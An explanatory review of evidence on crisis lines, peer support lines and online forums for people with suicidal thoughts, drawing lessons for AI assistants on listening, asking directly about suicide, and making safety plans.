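# What AI assistants can learn from crisis lines, peer support and online communities

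## Why compare AI assistants with crisis lines and peer communities?

A mental health crisis is a period in which distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope, often with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. People in crisis have been able to call volunteer listeners since the 1950s and write to strangers in online forums since the 1990s. Many now also write to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are general-purpose conversational systems built on large language models. Their makers did not design them as crisis services, but users still tell them about wanting to die. Crisis lines and forums have responded to people who say this for decades, and researchers have listened to the calls, read the threads and followed up some of the people who used these services. The evidence on AI assistants is more recent and more limited, so the human services are the best available guide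 to what a good answer looks like.

### The scale

Most later work repeats an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation (thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan) or intent in 0.05% of messages. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

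A newer rate is hard to find. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still uses the 2025 data. But the number of users has grown to 1.2 billion a week, according to OpenAI, and at an unchanged rate that would mean 1.8 million people. Both the user count and the rate are uncertain. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. OpenAI also warned from the start that its rates might change materially as its methods improved.

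Rare events are also hard to count. If 150 of every 100,000 users wrote about a suicide plan in a given week, and an automatic detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would add about 100 false cases to the 150 true ones. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off but gives no error rate for its own detector, which may also miss people who only hint. Others tend to drop OpenAI's caution when they quote the figure. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) write in *VERA-MH*, a safety test for chatbots, that 1.2 million people a week "express suicide intent or plan", where OpenAI wrote of "potential" planning or intent. The estimate shows that the number is very large, but it is not precise.

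Surveys show wider use of AI for milder problems. In an early 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 16% of adults said they had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year before. The question covered feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so it included much more than crises. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, it was still unknown how many people would go to a chatbot specifically about suicidal thoughts.

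The evidence on whether chatbots displace human help is mixed. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot too. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults under 50, about a third used AI tools for mental health concerns more than once a week, yet the great majority would still turn first to family and friends. But roughly one in four of the AI users reported seeking human counselling less since they started using the tools. The survey sample came from a commercial panel and is not nationally representative.

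### Who answers on the human side

The human helpers differ in who they are, what they have learned, who else can see the exchange and how fast they reply.

| Helper | Who answers | Usual training | Setting | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Trained volunteers or paid counsellors | Tens of hours, then supervised shifts | Private, one to one | Live, sometimes after a wait |
| Non-emergency peer line ("warmline") | People with their own history of similar difficulties | A peer-support course, often with a certificate | Private, one to one | Live, often in limited hours |
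| Peer supporter | The same, working in clinics, charities and support groups | The same | Private or in a small group | Live, usually at an agreed time |
| Online peer community | Any member who chooses to reply | None | Public, usually under a pseudonym | After minutes, hours or days, or never |
| Moderator | A volunteer member or a platform's paid staff | Varies; often nothing formal | Public rules, private messages | Usually delayed |
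| Community helper | A teacher, coach, priest, colleague or other non-clinician | From an hour or two to two days | Private, face to face | Live, if the helper happens to be there |

Three crisis lines recur in the research. In the United States, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline takes calls, texts and chats and routes them to more than 200 local centres. Volunteers at Samaritans, which Chad Varah founded in London in 1953, answer calls to 116 123 from the United Kingdom and Ireland. At Crisis Text Line, which began in the United States in 2013, volunteers with about 30 hours of online training exchange messages with people who contact the service, while paid supervisors monitor the conversations. Crisis Text Line is the closest of the three to an AI assistant, because its volunteers have only typed words to go on and cannot hear distress in a person's voice.

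Warmlines and peer supporters rely on a different qualification, personal experience of similar problems. They mostly serve people who are struggling but not in immediate danger, though the boundary isn't strict. Now Matters Now, a US suicide prevention non-profit, runs peer groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Its chief executive, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, told NPR that many members now occasionally turn to chatbots too.

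In an online peer community, nobody is scheduled to reply. The best-studied example is r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum that opened in December 2008. Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces*, collected 59,607 of its posts from May 2023 to February 2024, or about 1,400 a week. Posts received 2.5 comments on average, the median comment was 11 words long, and 19.5% of posts had no comments. Some of those posters may have received private messages, which the data don't include. The forum had more than 516,000 members in February 2025 and eight active moderators, who enforce its rules and respond when a member seems to be in danger. The rules forbid "tough love", guilt-tripping and any encouragement of suicide. The forum offers company but deliberately limits instruction by advising members not to recommend particular therapies, self-help methods or medicines.

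Community helpers, whom researchers often call gatekeepers, are people who meet others in everyday life. Short courses such as QPR ("Question, Persuade, Refer") and the two-day ASIST workshop teach them to notice a crisis, ask about suicide directly and connect the person to help. They are not expected to provide treatment. Some researchers see this limited role as a model for AI assistants.

### Why another person matters

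The American psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005 to explain why many people think about suicide but few act on the thought. According to the theory, a serious attempt becomes likely only when three conditions are present together. The first, thwarted belongingness, is the sense of having no place among other people, whether from being lonely or from caring for others who do not care back. The second, perceived burdensomeness, is a person's belief that others would be better off without them, and it usually comes with self-hatred. Together these two produce the wish to die. The third, acquired capability, is a lower fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain, which people develop through repeated painful or frightening experiences.

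Belonging and burden are beliefs about other people, so human contact can help. Someone who stays on the phone at three in the morning, or writes back to a stranger, gives the person some evidence against both. Conversation can do much less about acquired capability, which builds up over years. Other measures matter more here, such as a safety plan, which is a short written list, made with the person, of warning signs, coping steps, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer.

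The theory also explains why people who need help avoid asking for it. People seriously thinking about suicide "believe that they are a burden on others", the psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR, and a person who believes that will hesitate to wake a friend. An AI assistant removes this obstacle because using it doesn't disturb anyone. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that fear of burdening others was among the reasons people gave for turning to AI in a crisis. But if the theory is right, a person who confides only in an AI never finds out that the friend would have wanted the call, so their belief that they are a burden is never tested. This is an inference from the theory, and experiments would need to test whether a warm reply from software eases the sense of not belonging or only postpones it.

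There are alternatives to the interpersonal theory. The three-step theory starts from psychological pain and hopelessness and treats connection to others as protective. The integrated motivational-volitional model centres on feelings of defeat and entrapment. Shimgekar and colleagues preferred the interpersonal theory for their forum study because much of what people write there concerns relationships, and they found its themes throughout the posts. This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem, because they sorted the posts with key phrases taken from the theory's own literature and had no information on what the posters went on to do.

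### Immediate and later outcomes

Whether a service helps depends on when outcomes are measured. An immediate outcome is a change during or just after the contact, such as the caller feeling less distressed or less suicidal, or agreeing on a next step. A later outcome is what happens over the following weeks or months, such as starting treatment, attempting suicide or dying. Most studies of crisis services measure immediate outcomes, but later outcomes matter more, and an immediate improvement does not guarantee a later one.

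A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a service, would show most clearly how the service affects later outcomes. Such trials of crisis lines are rare. Few researchers would turn away a suicidal caller for the sake of a control group, and anyone they did turn away could ring another line. Many callers are anonymous, so researchers cannot find them three months later. A person at the worst point of a crisis is also in a poor position to consent to research.

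It is also hard to test in a trial whether a service prevents suicide, because suicide is far rarer than suicidal thoughts and a trial needs enough cases to detect a difference. Ajmani and colleagues cite an estimate that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, while Belli and colleagues give a little over 48,000 deaths for 2024. In a hypothetical case where 1 caller in 100 attempts suicide in the months after a call, and a better service would cut that by a quarter, a trial would need about 22,000 callers in each group by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). If the outcome were death, and ten times rarer, the trial would need about 220,000 in each group.

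Researchers have to use other methods. In silent monitoring, trained observers listen to live calls and rate what the helper and caller do. Other studies compare a caller's distress at the start and end of the call, or call back people who agree to a follow-up. Before-and-after comparisons somewhat overstate how much a service helps, because people tend to call when they feel worst and many would have felt better an hour later anyway.

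Research on AI assistants mostly stops even earlier, at the text of the reply. Ajmani and colleagues observe that most evaluations use made-up prompts and grade what the system writes. In *VERA-MH*, one language model plays 100 fictional users with different levels of suicide risk, and another grades the chatbot's side of the conversation against a rubric that clinicians wrote. *VERA-MH* explicitly tests safety and doesn't measure whether the chatbot helps anyone, so a reply can score well and leave a real reader just as desperate.

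### Three kinds of help, and what sets an assistant apart

Human helpers offer a person in crisis three kinds of help: presence, reliable information and referral. Presence means staying in attentive, respectful contact without rushing to solve the problem or end the exchange. Reliable information includes what a crisis line does with a call and how long an acute crisis tends to last. Referral means connecting the person to someone else. It ranges from a cold referral, where the helper only gives the person a number, to a warm handover, where the helper stays while making the connection and tells the next helper what is needed. A crisis line tries to provide all three. r/SuicideWatch is strong on presence and holds back on advice, while community helpers are trained to refer people to others.

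An AI assistant can attempt each of these, but it is unusual in being always available. 988 and Samaritans also run day and night, but a caller may have to queue and a volunteer's shift ends, whereas an assistant replies within seconds and continues for as long as the person keeps typing. This is an obvious strength for presence, but it also means that nothing in the situation prompts the person to turn to anybody else.

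Unlike a peer supporter, an assistant has not lived through anything like what the person is facing, so it would be lying if it told them "I was there, and it passed".

A conversation with an AI assistant also has no audience. On a forum, other members can correct a bad reply, and silent readers may benefit from a good one. A call to a crisis line is private, but at least one other person then knows about the crisis. When someone turns to an assistant, it may be that nobody else knows. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of the young chatbot users they surveyed had told no one that they used chatbots for mental health advice.

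The last difference is the power to act outside the chat. A crisis counsellor who believes a caller's life is in immediate danger can send emergency services, and a teacher can walk a pupil to the school nurse. Forum members can do neither for a pseudonymous stranger, and AI assistants can also do little. ChatGPT shows users local crisis resources, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, and since May 2026 it has been able to alert a person the user has named in advance, but only if the user has switched the feature on in settings. When an NPR producer opened a new account to see how users learn of the feature, she found no mention of it during set-up. When she asked the chatbot about it directly, it first answered that she might be thinking of another app.

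## Do crisis lines help, and what in the conversation makes the difference?

People who contact a crisis line usually end the conversation less distressed and less suicidal than when they started. Researchers have found this in several countries, for both phone and text conversations, using different measures. It is much less certain that the lines prevent suicides, and two 2026 analyses of the American 988 line disagree. Most of the evidence on what helpers should do is correlational, but it fairly consistently links better outcomes to helpers who are warm and who listen first, then work out a plan.

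### Distress usually falls during the contact

The broadest recent overview is *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review, which maps the studies on a question without formally grading their quality. The review included 24 of the 1,897 records found in a search for research since 2005 on easily accessible help for suicidal adults. Nine studies covered telephone lines, seven covered text-based help, and eight covered outreach messages and educational programmes. Talking or writing to a counsellor was consistently associated with lower distress and less suicidal thinking. Only one text service had mixed results, a Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to one another.

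The review has some errors of detail. For example, its text gives 4,657 callers as the largest telephone sample, but its table lists a study of 63,696. The evidence it covers also has two large gaps. Most studies measured outcomes immediately after the contact, and none of the few randomised trials compared talking to a crisis counsellor with not talking to one. An older review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), did grade its studies. It rated about 80% of its 33 studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, and judged the overall strength of the evidence to be low.

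*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007), one of the early large studies, assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres at the start and end of their calls, and reached 380 of them again within about three weeks. Intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain kept falling in the following weeks, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of those reached had thought about suicide again. Intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of later suicidality.

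Later studies differ mainly in who did the rating. Britton, Karras and colleagues (2022) had independent coders, rather than the counsellors, rate the first and last segments of 647 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line. The coders found less distress, suicidal ideation and urgency at the end. In Belgium, 487 callers answered an automated survey before and after the call and reported similar improvements. The study of 63,696 callers, from Taiwan, used the national hotline's own records and found that distress and suicidality fell in every group of callers. A sample that large practically rules out chance, but it doesn't remove any bias in how the hotline recorded its calls. All three results come from the summaries by Spahn and colleagues.

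Callers' improvement can be statistically significant but still modest. For *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers* (1997), Mishara and Daigle had observers listen to 617 calls from suicidal people to two centres. The observers saw depressed mood lift in 14% of the calls and stay the same in 85%. Suicidal urgency fell in 27%.

Callers themselves are far more positive. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 US centres in 2020 and 2021, on average 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, 71.7% "a lot" and 26.0% "a little". Three people said it had made things a little worse. Counting both answers again, 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves.

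The last figure comes from asking people what they would have done without the call, which nobody can know. The answers are also not entirely consistent. In the same interviews, 111 callers said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts, but only 44 said the question did not apply because they were not at risk of acting. Even allowing for the seven who said the call had not stopped them and for a few missing answers, more than 50 people must have said both that they were not at all likely to act and that the call stopped them. Some callers were probably expressing gratitude or relief. The figure is good evidence that people valued the call, but it does not show how many lives were saved.

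The interviews also show the limits of a single conversation. Of the callers interviewed, 40.8% had thought about killing themselves again since the call, almost the same proportion as in the 2007 study. Among those who had been extremely likely to act, the figure was 51.6%. Callers already in treatment were more likely to have had these thoughts again than those who were not (50.3% against 32.6%), probably because their problems were longer-lasting.

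### What weakens these results

Nearly all of these studies lack a comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the call from recovery that would have happened anyway. Statisticians call this drift back towards normal "regression to the mean". Suppose that callers' distress averages 5 on a ten-point scale over an ordinary month and 9 when they dial. If scores an hour apart correlate at 0.75 and have the same spread, the expected average an hour later is 5 + 0.75 × (9 − 5) = 8. Distress would fall by a point without any help, and in a sample of thousands that fall would be highly statistically significant.

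Missing callers are the other main problem. In the interviews by Gould and colleagues, counsellors asked 1,169 callers for permission to contact them, and 77% agreed. The researchers randomly selected some of those who agreed, found 620 eligible, and interviewed 437. At these rates, about 54% of the people asked would have ended up in the sample. Even if the call had helped nobody outside the sample, it would still have helped about half of the people asked, so refusals alone can't explain the result. But the counsellors chose whom to ask, did not approach anyone who needed emergency services, and could not ask callers who had already hung up.

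People who leave early matter even more in text services. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* (2025) tracked the emotional tone of what people wrote in 6,207 counselling sessions. The 18% whose tone got worse had almost ten times the odds of leaving prematurely as the largest group, whose tone dipped and then recovered. They were also somewhat more likely to report suicidal thoughts. A survey at the end of a chat will therefore miss many of the people for whom it went badly.

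Counsellors can also misjudge who is at risk. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, 2007) followed up 801 callers whom staff had classed as not suicidal. Nearly 12% said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since.

Crisis lines could fill some of these gaps themselves, but mostly don't. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026), 988 centres still lack meaningful data on what support callers received and how they fared afterwards.

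### Has 988 reduced suicide deaths?

Researchers have looked for an effect of crisis lines on suicide rates since the 1960s, with little success. An appendix to *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, lists the early attempts. In one, from 1969, the suicide rate in Los Angeles County rose after a hotline opened. In another, from 1995, Canadian provinces with more crisis centres tended to have lower rates, but the researchers did not test whether the pattern could be due to chance.

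The launch of 988 in July 2022 offered a better opportunity, because the short number and more than $1.5 billion in new funding greatly increased use. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes an analysis by Patel, Liu and Jena in the medical journal *JAMA*. They used death records from before the launch to forecast how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024. The forecast was 39,901, but 35,529 died, 11% fewer.

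In the ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146%), suicides in this age group were 18.2% below the forecast, compared with 10.6% below in the ten states where calls grew least (by 24%). Several checks supported a link with 988. The drop below the forecast was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less. Cancer deaths showed no significant change, and England, which had no comparable launch, had no similar fall in suicides among young people.

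Calls grew about six times as much in the first group of states as in the second, but the shortfall in deaths was less than twice as large. A straight line through these two points puts the shortfall at about 9% in a state where calls had not grown at all. Two points make a very crude line, but it suggests that most of the national fall had some other cause, or that 988 helped in ways call numbers don't capture. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, pointed out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally.

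*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) found that the launch of 988 had no detectable effect on suicide deaths. Before the launch, in-state centers left many more calls unanswered in some states than in others, so those states had more to gain from the new funding. The paper used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in those states with changes elsewhere. The states with large gaps answered more calls after the launch, but the estimates rule out even modest short-run reductions in suicide mortality.

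Hansen and colleagues tested whether extra capacity to answer calls saved lives. Their method cancels out anything that changed in all states at once, which keeps them from mistaking a national trend for an effect of 988. But it would also hide a benefit that every state shared, such as a number that people can remember. The analysis by Patel and colleagues could detect such a benefit but can't separate it from other national changes. Hansen and colleagues' design is stronger on the narrower question of capacity. For now, it is reasonable to say that crisis lines relieve distress and that nobody has shown convincingly that they lower the suicide rate.

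### Listening in on helpers

If lines help during the call, the next step is to find out which parts of the conversation help. In the largest attempt, *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention*, Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle (2007) first drew up models of good practice from the literature and from surveys of crisis centres. Observers then silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in 1-800-SUICIDE, a US network that preceded 988, and rated what the helpers did.

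Most of the help fit two models. In active listening, the helper reflects back what the caller says and feels, so that callers can find their own way forward. In collaborative problem solving, the helper asks about the person and the problem and suggests possible plans.

In a companion paper, the same researchers examined how helpers' behaviour related to changes in callers during 1,431 crisis calls. Empathy, respect, a supportive approach with good contact, and collaborative problem solving were associated with better outcomes, but active listening was not. Callers were also less likely to hang up on helpers who were empathetic, respectful and collaborative, according to Hoffberg and colleagues' account of the study.

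What the observers rated may explain why empathy mattered and active listening did not. Active listening is a set of techniques, such as restating a sentence or naming a feeling, that a helper can carry out mechanically. A caller who hears "it sounds like you feel hopeless" for the fifth time may well conclude that nobody is listening. Empathy and respect, by contrast, describe how the helper came across.

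The observers also heard a lot of poor practice. Helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers whether they were thinking about suicide. When callers did report suicidal thoughts, helpers failed to ask 46% of them about a plan. About one call in six (15.6%) fell below the researchers' minimum standard, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. In two others, the research team started an emergency rescue because the helper had not. The calls date from 2003 and 2004, and the US network has since adopted standards for assessing suicide risk. But the calls show that human helpers vary widely in quality, and an AI assistant should be compared with actual helpers as well as ideal ones.

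The Mishara and Daigle study from ten years earlier can be read as compatible with the finding on active listening, although it seems to contradict it. Observers sorted the responses of 110 volunteers into 20 categories and grouped these into a directive style and a "Rogerian" one, named after the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who taught therapists to accept and reflect rather than steer. Callers' depression eased more when volunteers used more Rogerian responses. But all the volunteers were already fairly directive, so the study shows that adding some acceptance to an active style goes with better results, not that reflection alone is enough.

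Both studies have the weakness that callers influence helpers too. It is easier to be warm and to make plans with someone who is already calming down, and a furious or silent caller can make a good helper look bad. Ratings of the helper's manner are also less reliable than ratings of the caller's distress. When Jaycox and colleagues had two monitors rate the same 18 calls, the monitors' agreement was 0.92 for the caller's distress at the start, where 1 is perfect, but 0.56 for the helper's empathy and 0.37 for respect. However, 18 calls is a small sample, and Mishara's team reported high agreement between its own observers.

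### Listening first, then planning

Average ratings for a whole call don't show the order of events. In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) examined how the mix of listening and problem solving changes during a conversation. They coded everything counsellors wrote as one or the other in 269 online chats with suicidal adults using a crisis centre for the first time. They separately classified 202 of the chats as ending resolved, for example with a clear fall in distress, and 67 as unresolved.

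Listening made up an average of 63% of what counsellors did in resolved chats and 67% in unresolved ones, with problem solving making up less. The two kinds of chat differed more clearly in how they developed. Both began mostly with listening and moved towards problem solving. This shift slowed in the middle of resolved chats but continued to the end, whereas in unresolved chats it stalled and counsellors then moved back towards listening.

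The study does not show whether counsellors fail because they stop working on a plan, or go back to listening because the person has rejected every suggestion and is still in despair. In the second case, listening is probably the right thing to do. The sample also left out chats shorter than 30 minutes, and so most people who gave up early. But the sequence matches other work that Cox and colleagues review. Althoff and colleagues (2016) analysed the language of counsellors answering text messages, mostly from people who were not suicidal, and found the same movement from exploring the problem to solving it. Laboratory studies of how people get over upsetting events suggest that comfort has to lower distress and build trust before a person can use advice or see things differently, which would explain the sequence.

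An invented example shows how listening alone differs from listening followed by planning. A man writes to a crisis line at one in the morning that he has lost his job, hasn't told his wife, and thinks his family would be better off without him.

In the first version, the counsellor answers that this sounds like a very lonely thing to carry. He agrees, and says he lies awake going over it. She says he must be exhausted, and he is. After half an hour, she has named each of his feelings correctly and he has thanked her. But she has not asked whether he is thinking of suicide, and he has no more idea than before how to get through the night.

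The second version begins the same way, and she spends just as long on his account of the past few weeks. Then she asks, "When you say they'd be better off without you, are you thinking about killing yourself?" He says he is, most nights. She thanks him for telling her and asks what made tonight worse. He says a letter came from the bank this morning. She asks what has got him through the other nights, and he says he usually sits with the dog until it passes. He tells her he has thought about how he would do it, and together they work out how to put that out of his reach. His brother works nights and would answer a message, so he messages him while she waits. Before they finish, he writes down what he will do if the thoughts come back tomorrow.

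The counsellor in the second version still spends most of her time listening. She also asks directly about suicide, shows some curiosity about what already works for him, and makes a plan mostly from his answers. Interviews by Gould and colleagues support these additions. Callers rated how far the counsellor had connected with them, solved problems with them and helped them stay safe. Higher ratings on all three were associated with a more helpful call and fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. Of the callers who had made a plan for a future crisis, 73.4% said the call did a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those without one. Having a plan did not make suicidal thoughts less likely to return, so a plan may be better understood as preparation for when they do.

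Some services train counsellors to follow a set order in conversations. Counsellors on the Dutch 113 chat line learn five phases: make contact, clarify the story, set a goal, work on the goal and close. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*.

A helper who follows this order should expect the person's language to become more negative before it recovers, as it did in 63% of the counselling sessions in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* (2025) found a similar pattern, with a small early rise in negative language before a steady decline. People need negative language to describe what is wrong, so a helper who mistakes it for a sign of failure may give advice too soon.

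### Training and who answers

A trial of counsellor training comes closest to showing cause and effect. Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) randomised when each of 17 US centres received the ASIST workshop, without withholding calls from anyone. Observers rated 1,507 calls, some with counsellors who had taken the workshop and some with counsellors who had not yet taken it.

Callers who spoke to the trained counsellors were more likely to seem less suicidal, less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. Hoffberg and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.74 for "less suicidal" and ratios between 1.31 and 1.46 for the other three. If 40% of callers seemed less suicidal after speaking to an untrained counsellor, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 54% with a trained one. Trained counsellors were also more likely to explore callers' reasons for living and their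 mixed feelings about dying.

According to Jaycox and colleagues, the training made a significant difference to six of 23 measures of what counsellors did and to four of seven changes in callers. With that many tests, one or two could come out positive by chance. The trial also didn't follow callers after the call, so it doesn't show how they did in the following weeks. Even so, it is important evidence that crisis lines in general can help. If callers simply calmed down by themselves, the counsellor's training should have made no difference to them, so at least some of the improvement must come from what counsellors do.

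Other training has had less effect. The Dutch 113 line taught its chat counsellors motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out a person's own reasons for change, and compared their chats with the usual approach. Spahn and colleagues report that suicidal thoughts eased with both approaches, with no significant difference between them. The trial was not randomised, and the usual approach was already well structured, which left less room for improvement.

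It seems to matter less whether the helper is a professional. Spahn and colleagues cite a comparison of volunteers with paid staff by Mishara, Daigle and colleagues (2016), based on 1,206 monitored calls, which found no significant differences in callers' suicidal urgency or depression. That summary is incomplete, because the paper's title refers to studies in both the United States and Quebec, and Hoffberg and colleagues list it as two separate studies, whereas Spahn and colleagues describe a single Canadian sample. The finding of no difference may therefore not apply to the American centres. The results give no reason to think that a crisis line needs clinicians to answer its phones, which is useful to know because 71% of the 988 Lifeline centres that responded to a survey cited by Pew Charitable Trusts have trouble with staffing. They also suggest that what matters is a set of skills that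 people can learn fairly quickly.

### The wording of messages

Text services record every word, so researchers can study wording in far more conversations than silent monitoring allows. Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2024), in *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations*, started from 404,017 Crisis Text Line conversations after which the texter had said whether the counsellor seemed "genuinely concerned" for their well-being. Perceived concern matters because earlier research on the same service found that texters who sensed it were also more likely to feel less suicidal by the end.

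The researchers, who work for Crisis Text Line, measured 140 features of each conversation. They trained a statistical model on a sample of 50,000 conversations and tested it on another 10,000. The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means texters were more likely to sense concern when the feature was stronger, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to. Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average conversation and one that is clearly above average on that feature.

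| Feature of the counsellor's messages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| More positive emotional tone overall | 1.53 |
| More words in total | 1.17 |
| More affirmations, such as "You should be proud of yourself for..." | 1.10 |
| More stock phrases from the template bank | 0.94 |
| Slower replies than the texter's | 0.94 |
| More talk about the counsellor's own experiences | 0.93 |
| Reading level further above the texter's | 0.90 |
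| Longer messages than the texter's, turn by turn | 0.77 |
| Tone further from the texter's | 0.66 |

The largest effects concern how closely the counsellor's messages matched the texter's. Texters liked a positive tone, but not one far from their own, and they liked counsellors who wrote a lot over the whole conversation but didn't answer short messages with long replies. The individual features matter less than the table may suggest. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so most of what makes a counsellor seem concerned lies outside these measures. Buda and colleagues also acknowledge that cause and effect may be reversed, because a counsellor can be more cheerful with someone who already feels better.

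Spahn and colleagues summarise smaller Canadian studies that examined what was said as well as how. In 112 text conversations about suicide, Côté and Mishara (2022) found that longer exchanges contained more thorough exploration and more planning, and were associated with better outcome ratings. In their later study of 146 texters, 78% said they felt less upset afterwards, and 54% said they felt more able to cope. The gap may arise because a good conversation comforts people quickly, while building their confidence takes more work.

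### Writing to a machine

Much of this should carry over to an AI assistant, because crisis support already works in text chats. A Dutch analysis of 526 crisis chats found results comparable to those of telephone hotlines. In a survey of 13,130 people who had used the US Lifeline's chat service, two-thirds of the suicidal respondents said it had helped and 45% felt less suicidal. Among phone callers, 98% felt helped, but the lack of a voice may not explain the whole difference. The chat figures come from automated surveys and the phone figure from interviews with people who had agreed to talk. Chat users also tend to be more distressed to begin with.

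The clearest lessons are that an assistant can ask directly about suicide, let the person tell the story, stay with them if their mood dips, and then help them work out the next few hours, in that order. It can do this every time, which the helpers of 2003 did not. The findings on wording also suggest avoiding stock paragraphs of sympathy, which are templates, and long, well-organised answers to one-line messages, which are the kind of mismatch that texters disliked. Warm language carries a different risk. An assistant can affirm a person's courage in speaking up, but it should not also agree that the family would be better off without them.

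The same words may not have the same effect when software writes them. When Crisis Text Line asked people whether they believed their counsellor was genuinely concerned about them, they were judging a volunteer who had chosen to be there. Someone who knows the reply comes from a program may find it kind and useful without believing that anyone is concerned. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to give people the same replies and vary only what they are told about who wrote them.

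A voice also carries information that text leaves out. On the phone, a helper can hear crying, slurred speech or a sudden flat calm, and can notice that someone has walked into the room. A caller who cannot speak can still hear another person breathing on the line, while in a chat a pause looks the same whether the person is thinking, has fallen asleep or is in danger. An assistant has even less information than a human helper who is texting if it only waits for the next message and never asks whether the person is still there.

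Some of what counsellors achieve depends on actions outside the conversation. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, examined 491 reports of calls in which the counsellor believed the caller might soon attempt suicide. In 76.4% of them, the counsellor and the caller worked together to keep the caller safe. This is largely a matter of conversation, and an assistant could attempt it. In 24.6%, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation.

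## Do online peer communities help people in crisis or harm them?

Online peer communities comfort many of their members and leave a minority feeling worse. Controlled trials show that organised peer support online modestly reduces depression and anxiety, but they offer little evidence about suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most studies of suicide and online communities are surveys or analyses of posts, which rarely let researchers separate a community's effect from the state people were in when they joined. Moderation seems to make harm less likely, though the evidence for its other benefits is weaker than it first appears.

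### How a community could help

*Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums* (Marshall, Booth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how forums work. It is a realist synthesis, a review in which researchers try to explain how and in what circumstances a service produces its effects, instead of averaging results. The team drew on 102 documents and interviews with 18 people who run or moderate forums. Their explanations are well-grounded hypotheses, but the team did not measure the effects.

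Shared experience is central to the account. People who read about others in the same situation may see their own reactions as normal, blame themselves less and feel that they belong. Anonymity helps them say things they would otherwise be too ashamed to say. One moderator described a woman who disclosed domestic abuse on a forum after seeing a midwife, a GP and a health visitor in person without telling any of them.

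Members can also help each other, which a caller to a crisis line cannot do. Marshall and colleagues found that people get satisfaction from knowing their posts have helped someone, particularly when that person thanks them. In *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health*, Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025) surveyed 791 users of seven UK forums and found that 29% had come partly to help others. For someone who feels like a burden, a stranger's thanks is direct evidence that they aren't one, though nobody seems to have tested whether it weakens the belief.

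Forums are also open at any hour, though a post made at night may go unanswered until morning. In a national survey, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content*, not wanting to burden others was among the most common reasons people gave for seeking support online.

Each of these advantages can also be a disadvantage. Anonymity protects bullies as well as people who feel ashamed. If nobody replies to a painful post, the isolation that led someone to write it can get worse. Members' stories about mental health services encourage others to seek care when the experience was good, but may put them off when it was bad.

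### Trials and surveys with favourable results

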